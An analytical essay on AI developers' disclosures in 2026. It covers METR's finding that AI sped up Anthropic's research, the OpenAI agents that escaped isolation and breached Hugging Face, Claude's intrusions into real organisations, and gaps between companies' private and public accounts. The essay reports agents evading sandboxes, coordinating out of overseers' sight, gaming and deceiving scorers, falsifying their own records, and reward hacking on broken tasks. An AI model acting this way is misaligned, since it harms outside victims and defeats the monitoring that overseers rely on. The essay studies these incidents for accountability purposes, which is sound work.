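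In reply to Ord, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pointed out that the test scores were the part of the evidence METR was allowed to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply is fair, but it cannot persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement, because outsiders cannot see the redacted evidence.

METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls, to 1.4, when the data include all developers' models rather than only Anthropic's. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier rate may look too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration was only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, so comparisons with them understate its progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt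 on it, but was convinced.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an earlier analysis of the whole industry, gives some evidence for catching up. It examined four public measures from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of faster progress in three. Reasoning models had brought a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than its competitors, its progress would have sped up later too. But METR's comparison begins in March 2024 and its result depends most on the newest models, so catching up seems unlikely to explain all of it.

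Revenue is an even less reliable sign of acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annualized rate, eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up.

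In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's data on real research tasks showed no improvement in 2026, although OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen. Even if Naam is right, success rates could have stayed flat because researchers were giving better agents harder tasks. His argument also predates METR's data on Anthropic's newest models, so it doesn't rebut METR's result.

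Some people who had expected less acceleration changed their minds in November. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year and now says he was seriously wrong. Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, although she had not seen the redacted evidence. These reactions suggest that the finding surprised informed people, but they do not independently confirm it, because most of these people were relying on METR too.

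### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more computing power each year before October 2025, and steady growth in compute would have kept the scores on their old path. This does not fully address Ord's point that Anthropic may have used some of its growing supply on one unusually large run.

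METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but describes the figure as a guess with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning, but some is public. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Rodriguez explains that METR considered more hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as alternative explanations. Any of these could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. In interviews, several researchers also said AI had greatly sped up their own area. One said the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

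Other evidence weakens the case that AI caused the acceleration. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. METR believes that other causes played a large part at first. Timing is weak evidence of AI's effect when a company is also hiring quickly and changing its methods, although AI's role was growing as the acceleration continued.

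If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would account for a rate of

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old one. Staff told METR that AI does this mainly by assisting researchers. In some parts of model training, though, they saw early signs that AI was making contributions on its own.

### Anthropic's own verdict

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

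In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's estimate two months later conflicts with this less than the headlines suggest. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. METR also included models that Anthropic finished training in the autumn. And a total acceleration of 1.9, mostly but not entirely due to AI, is close enough to the threshold that small differences in method could change the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

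Anthropic soon changed its position. In its amended prospectus, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in a further amendment on 10 November it said that it had done so. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expectation, but a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and this one depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can test.

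Anthropic could explain how it reached the decision. On 5 November, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its pace, ETV Bharat reported. No separate report seems to have appeared by early December. The report would be most useful if it gave the AECI scores and dates of the internal models, so that others could fit their own trend lines.

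### Whether the acceleration can feed on itself

If better models speed up research, the next models should arrive sooner and speed it up further. Cotra calculates that this process, naively extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling of speed does not have to lead to another doubling, because each new improvement takes more work as the easy ones run out.

Suppose that each generation of models makes research 30% faster, but each equally large improvement takes 50% more work than the last. The next improvement will then take 1.5 / 1.3, or about 1.15, times as long as the previous one, and progress will gradually slow down. If it takes only 20% more work, it will arrive in about 0.92 times the time, and progress will keep speeding up. A small difference between these two rates can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Parker Whitfill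 and Tom Cunningham discuss this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note listed by METR about a new paper that models whether the feedback between better models and faster research could sustain itself. Recursive self-improvement would mean that AI systems designed and trained their own successors without human researchers.

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence that a shortage of new methods, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It does not have much confidence in this conclusion, because its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so other researchers cannot check it for bottlenecks that METR missed. The finding is only about whether progress can continue, and progress could continue without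 getting any faster.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on his essay, describes a new Anthropic rule meant to slow the loop of AI building better AI. When the company trains a model stronger than any before it, it will keep that model out of capability research for 14 days. Researchers can still use the previous model during that time, and alignment and security work is exempt.

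## What do developers disclose when their systems go wrong?

Incident reports are useful evidence about how developers work in general. Developers have less choice about disclosing an incident than about publishing figures on the speed of their research, because the victim may already know that something happened. To explain the cause, a company also has to describe everyday matters that system cards rarely cover, such as which of its computers can reach each other and whether anyone reads the logs.

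### The main cases of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep each agent cut off from the internet and from the other agents, but some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the agents had obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories.

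Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for fictional targets. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which came from the security company Irregular, was connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

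The table also includes two earlier problems at OpenAI that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the company | Notice to victim or government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training | May | About 26 May, by one internal team | None reported | 5 August in outline, 26 August in full |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal service | 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June; full extent on 5 July | Maker of the software, 6 July | 26 August in full |
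| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | April to July | 23–24 July | 27 July, to the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | Later in 2026 |

Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was probably its own agents, and it told Hugging Face that day.

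Anthropic began searching its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into a real system. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The search took a day to find all three incidents, so the evidence would have been fairly easy to find earlier. It had been in the company's records for months, in the earliest case since April.

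This makes it hard to compare developers by the number of incidents they report. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, or it may not have looked for them. The table leaves out cases at Meta and Google, which became public through the press or a partner, not a dated company report. OpenAI's list was also incomplete. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported evidence from early September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

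In the Medicare case, the government heard about the event at least ten days after its discovery, compared with four days for the victims in the Anthropic case and less than a day for Hugging Face.

### How the companies revised their accounts

Both companies changed their first reports of the incident. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release model that was "even more capable", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). "Pre-release" had suggested that the second model would eventually go to customers, but the August report describes it as an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

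Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also added that Astra was not involved. The technical report states that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in Astra's family gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, partly by using material left over from the earlier activity. Both statements can be true, because the second attack did not involve Hugging Face. But a reader who saw only the first might conclude that the problem was confined to an unusual prototype. Dubach thinks such revisions are acceptable if a company dates and explains them, which seems right.

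Anthropic's revision was more important because it concerned the cause. In July, the company considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the test setup was more at fault than the model. Claude had reason to believe it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the assessment contradicts the July explanation, and describes evidence that the model's reasoning was biased.

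The July report already gave some reason to doubt the first explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models, an internal one, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic suggested that newer models might behave better, but acknowledged that three incidents under different conditions could not establish this.

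### Two reports on the same attack

OpenAI invited METR to examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its report.

The two reports agree on most of the basic facts. The internal research model did most of the damage, and METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were running on it. The agents used a shared internal service as an improvised message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. Both reports also found that agents tried to deceive the automated scorer but showed little or no sign of trying to deceive people.

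OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation when it covered Hugging Face's post-mortem. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers and to fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for information about that check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

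METR's explanation is better supported, because agents that already have the answers gain little by stealing them. The difference also affects what OpenAI should do. It could make the answers harder to steal by keeping them off the internet, but this would not stop agents from attacking any system that might contain information about how OpenAI scores them.

The reports also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their own records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found clear signs of falsified actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave it, or about 7%. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests. The monitors may use different logs from the ones METR read, but neither report explains this. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had METR's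 findings and could have addressed the difference.

METR's report is much more informative about how the agents worked together. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments to try to help the group, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in, although their written reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task. At least one refused and called the activity malicious, according to the copy of the report posted on LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

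Still, METR could not check OpenAI's account of its own conduct. They had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned fixes, and how the models had learned to behave this way. OpenAI also chose the period under review, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7–13 July. METR says it began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. Everything known about the warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI.

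METR had asked for more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal that outside investigators should trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought such an inquiry could take weeks or months. A LessWrong reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes.

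METR's findings have other limits. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used free model access worth about $400,000 to have agents analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the analysing agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had been dishonest. METR also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

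Anthropic planned a similar review and promised METR access to all the transcripts and the chance to sample from the relevant models. METR does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, separately assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report. They relied only on the internal version of that report and call their review relatively lightweight. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is also separate from its work on the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express pointed out.

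### What the reports revealed about ordinary practice

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a software environment meant to be separate from the others. But many containers used the same internal service for software packages and the same credentials to reach it, so the agents were isolated from each other only as long as none of them misused that service. Some containers also had limited web access, depending on the task. In Anthropic's case, neither Anthropic nor the other company involved, Irregular, knew that the test machines had internet access, and neither had checked carefully enough to find out.

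The reports also show that developers give their models many broken tasks. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the creators of the test think 30–40% may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures, we can compare how likely each kind of task was to come up:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

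An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. Part of the difference is that the unsolved tasks were hard, and agents have little reason to ask for help with easy ones. OpenAI also gave the agents more time to think than its customers can buy, and found that agents with more time were more likely to join the board.

Broken tasks are a problem in training too, because a model may learn that cheating is rewarded. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating and attempts to explore parts of the computer system that the task did not require had both become more common over the training runs that contributed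 to the incident. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks but, at the scale of its training, cannot guarantee that every task is solvable.

The company missed several opportunities to intervene before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents overloaded the shared service, and staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet.

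Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure both to notice the warnings and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. Even the alert of 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

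OpenAI has given two slightly different descriptions of what it monitored before the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that monitoring had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. The technical report, published eight days later, said that monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than on research workloads. The difference matters because the models learned much of this behaviour during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI was monitoring those runs, either its monitors missed the problem or nobody acted on what they found. If it was not, its oversight had a larger gap than the first description suggests.

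OpenAI has since removed the shared service from the research environment and isolated risky work more strictly. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, a run could continue unless someone found a reason to stop it.

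The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to do less of it. OpenAI writes that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement already knowing what had happened, and a future incident may look different. Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously.

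### What a "pause" means

Both companies also interrupted some of their training. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to a temporary halt in training at Anthropic. The company's own post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused only its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

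On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. On 25 July, the company stopped all work with the research model behind the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but some other research resumed during that time. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

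Even Astra-class models continued to run between 20 July and 6 August, although most of their computing power was for testing the new safety and security measures. After the security restrictions of 7 August, their allocation fell by another 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI's figures, a 17.2% rise in the allocation for other models offset about 85% of that drop.

These percentages allow us to work out the change in the total. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing power before the restrictions, the others must have had about 293. A week later, the figures were about 41 and 343:

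(41 + 343) / (100 + 293) ≈ 0.98

The total therefore fell by only about 2%. The restrictions greatly reduced work on one class of models but barely reduced OpenAI's reinforcement learning overall. The company may have intended this, since it was concerned about Astra's abilities. But someone who heard about restrictions on OpenAI's most capable model might have assumed that the company's research had slowed much more.

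The figures cover a single week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, so they exclude pretraining. They also describe the August restrictions rather than the earlier shutdown, which did reduce the total. Some of the increase for other models might have happened anyway, though researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the freed computing power.

A pause can therefore mean that a company stops using some of its computing power or that it moves that power to different models. Both can make sense, but only the first is likely to slow the company's research much. OpenAI similarly suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with the computing power that new restrictions free up.

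## Where do companies' private accounts differ from their public ones?

In its public risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim the same day. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date, had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster AI research.

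This is the clearest case of someone with private access reaching a different conclusion from the one a developer published. It does not prove that Anthropic published a conclusion it didn't believe, because METR drew on much more than the private report and had until the end of October to study the evidence.

### A factor of two

Anthropic and METR may have disagreed less about the facts than about how to express uncertainty. Suppose a company's best estimate is that AI has sped up its research by a factor of 1.8, and it is 95% confident that the true figure lies between 1.2 and 2.4. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 0.31, and the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is

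P(x > 2) = 1 − Φ((2 − 1.8) / 0.31) ≈ 0.26

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With these invented numbers, the company could honestly write that it does not believe it has reached a factor of two. It could also honestly write that it has plausibly done so. Readers would come away with very different impressions, and if the threshold is supposed to give early warning, a one-in-four chance is arguably enough to act on.

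As a precaution in biology, Anthropic treats its strongest models as above the lower weapons threshold without having established that they are. If it had followed the same rule for automated research, it might have declared the automated research threshold crossed in August. The precaution is less of a burden in biology, though, because Anthropic already has the safeguards in place.

The public claim and the company's safety policy also use slightly different measures. The claim is about uplift, while the policy's threshold is about acceleration. A company that hired many good researchers and also used AI heavily could double its earlier pace even if AI alone had not doubled it, which is why the policy also takes into account how much of the increase comes from AI.

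Anthropic changed how it defines its thresholds between the two risk reports of 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The old weapons threshold covered models that significantly help attackers. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the new one covers only models that can replace scarce human expertise. Zvi thought this a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. Someone who sees "below the threshold" in both reports could easily conclude that nothing had changed, even though the models had become more capable and the threshold had moved.

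### What the February report left out

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It found the report poorly supported but agreed with its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion based on the report alone. However, evidence from after the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in the relevant fields. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated such a field.

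In that case, the evidence outside the report was more reassuring than the evidence in it. So when a company's public argument is weak, the company may have chosen poor evidence for a correct conclusion rather than hidden something worse.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. METR thought AI could contribute to the same danger by greatly speeding up research while people still did part of the work. By August, Anthropic and METR were trying to measure this partial speedup.

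METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* has an appendix on the differences between its original and updated versions. METR recommends the original, which reviews the report as Anthropic first sent it. Without the original review, a reader of the corrected report might never learn what METR had found wrong.

Anthropic itself did not know some of what was missing in February. The company runs classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 vetted contractors gave feedback on the models. A setting intended only for Anthropic's employees had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so staff could not have found the problem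 from the logs alone.

In April, Anthropic also learned that several contractors had obtained a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without the biology classifiers for about two weeks. The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as suspicious, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but admitted that the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

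Anthropic found the fault in April and described it in the August report, so for about four months its private account was less favorable than its public one. For most of the year before it found the fault, both accounts had been wrong in the same way.

Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess how honest the August report was. The model's review described the report as mostly candid, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed and noted that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*. Anthropic had little reason to concede these points if they were false, though its own model is hardly an independent reviewer and could be wrong about what matters. Readers of the report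 alone can't judge how much the missing incident would have changed its conclusions.

Anthropic volunteered a good deal that made it look bad. The August report describes agents that had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring, and a production run in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Zvi came away with a somewhat better opinion of Anthropic, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst.

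### How a private review becomes public

Companies have let outsiders compare private and public versions of their reports for about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

The *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026 extended this kind of review to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. METR concluded that the companies'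 agents could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

Later reviews of Anthropic had different terms.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Review of the misalignment section | Assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Period or date | February–March 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
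| Access | Internal models and non-public information | The internal risk report only | Extensive internal data and interviews |
| Company's rights | Redact its own information; leave silently | Veto the review; redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| Redactions | Some, mostly unannounced | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness unless we also know how much the reviewer saw. The November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the October review, made only minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, and none to their conclusions. But the October reviewers had seen far less, so Anthropic had less to remove.

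A company's veto can also keep outsiders from learning that a review existed. Similarly, companies in the four-company pilot had the right to leave silently, so readers know that four stayed to the end but cannot tell whether a fifth started and then withdrew.

METR acknowledges that its dependence on the companies affected the pilot. It set a fairly high threshold for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither firmly established nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also allowed details supporting its main claims to be removed without noting each removal. The report's assurance that no important information is missing, except where noted, therefore depends on METR's view of what is important.

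A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator has less bargaining power because it needs the relationship more than the company does. This is probably right as long as the reviews are voluntary. If METR refuses to work with a company that demands too much, it loses its access, while the company loses only a review it had no obligation to commission. Still, METR stands by its conclusions, and the pilot gave it more independence than its earlier arrangements, under which companies had to approve some of its reports.

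The reviews can also make private work public. The pilot report included findings from an exercise in which someone embedded at Anthropic tested the company's defences. METR discussed some of those findings there for the first time.

### The dispute over redactions

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the speed of its research, according to passages Zvi quotes. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of material is missing. But it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

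Redactions can hide even the subject of a passage. The contents page of an earlier Anthropic risk report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted".

METR thinks the November report fails to make its evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Readers have to trust that judgement as well as METR's honesty, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Neither METR's staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it, and other experts might have done so differently.

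We can see how much depends on this trust with a simple calculation. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled, and let *r* be the probability that METR reaches the correct answer after seeing the private evidence. Once METR announces a doubling, the reader should put the chance at

0.3r / (0.3r + 0.7(1 − r))

This is 39% if *r* is 0.6 and 79% if *r* is 0.9. The reader has to guess *r* from METR's reputation and past work. METR expected diminishing returns and a heavy dependence on computing power, so a large acceleration would have surprised it. That counts in its favour, because a reviewer who changes their mind after seeing the evidence is usually more persuasive than one who expected the result.

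Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defends them by arguing that an explanation of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says the company is still weighing it.

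His argument about the roadmap is strongest for particular methods. If Anthropic has found a way to get more from each training run, publishing it would help every competitor. The argument is weaker for figures that only show how much faster the company is moving. Yet the redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates of the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A competitor who learned that one area of training had improved fivefold would know where to look for similar gains, but an overall figure for the company would reveal much less.

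Commercial interest and safety also favour the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic would have published if it had cared only about safety. If Buck and Anders are right that working inside a frontier developer gives people about two and a half months of foresight, much of the hidden material would soon lose its value to competitors, so Anthropic could release it after a fixed delay.

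A second outside group could also review the full 100 pages and publish only whether it agrees with METR, and how confidently. Competitors would learn almost nothing from this. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

### Models the public cannot use

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in the company's labs were not far ahead of those the public could use for free. That description would not have fit Anthropic two years later. Dario Amodei wrote, in a reply to a critic reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April, when only selected partners could use it.

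Amodei presents this delay as a sacrifice. He says Anthropic waited so that it could build stronger safeguards and give companies time to secure their software, and that it probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. That seems plausible, since Anthropic could have made money by selling the model immediately. But it could use the model for its own work in the meantime, so it lost less by waiting than a company that only sold its models would have.

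Some internal models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2, which it finished training in July. According to The Indian Express, METR's list of Anthropic's unreleased models includes one from 2022.

How far Model 2 was ahead of Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Zvi notes that it scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index. That is about five weeks of progress at the older rate of about 15 points a year, and less than three weeks at the newer rate of about 29. But on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

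Zvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills. If so, the usual public measure would miss the ability that matters most for the speed of research. Anthropic described Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and said this improvement was much smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

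Anthropic privately shared with METR scores for its finished internal models and forecasts of how a future model would score. Its public risk report covers only present models.

Even when outsiders have the same model, they rarely use it the way its developer does. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. OpenAI's figures suggest that this is not absurd. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, about 3,600 times what someone who spends $20 a month pays. The comparison is rough, because subscribers can often use more tokens than their fee would buy at the public price. But it shows why people who try a released model at home learn little about what hundreds of copies of it can do inside the company.

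There is much less to compare at Google and Meta. Both showed METR their strongest internal models in early 2026, but METR did not report how far ahead these were of the models customers could use.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described its own research differently to the public and to investors in the same week. On 5 November, McCandlish wrote publicly that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, and left the question of where Anthropic stood in relation to its safety policy to a later report. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in its amended share prospectus that it had met the policy's threshold.

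The prospectus was public, so the admission was not secret. McCandlish's statement was not false either, because a company can know that it has passed a threshold without knowing by how much. But people who followed Anthropic's safety posts had to wait for an answer that investors received within five days. A company about to sell shares has to correct its prospectus promptly if something important changes, or investors may sue, but it has no comparable deadline for a post about its safety policy.

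### Why the accounts differ

The differences have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Not yet twice as fast" and "plausibly past the threshold" can describe the same estimate | Publish the estimate and its range |
| Timing | Anthropic found the missing biology filters in April and reported them in August | Report serious faults when they are found |
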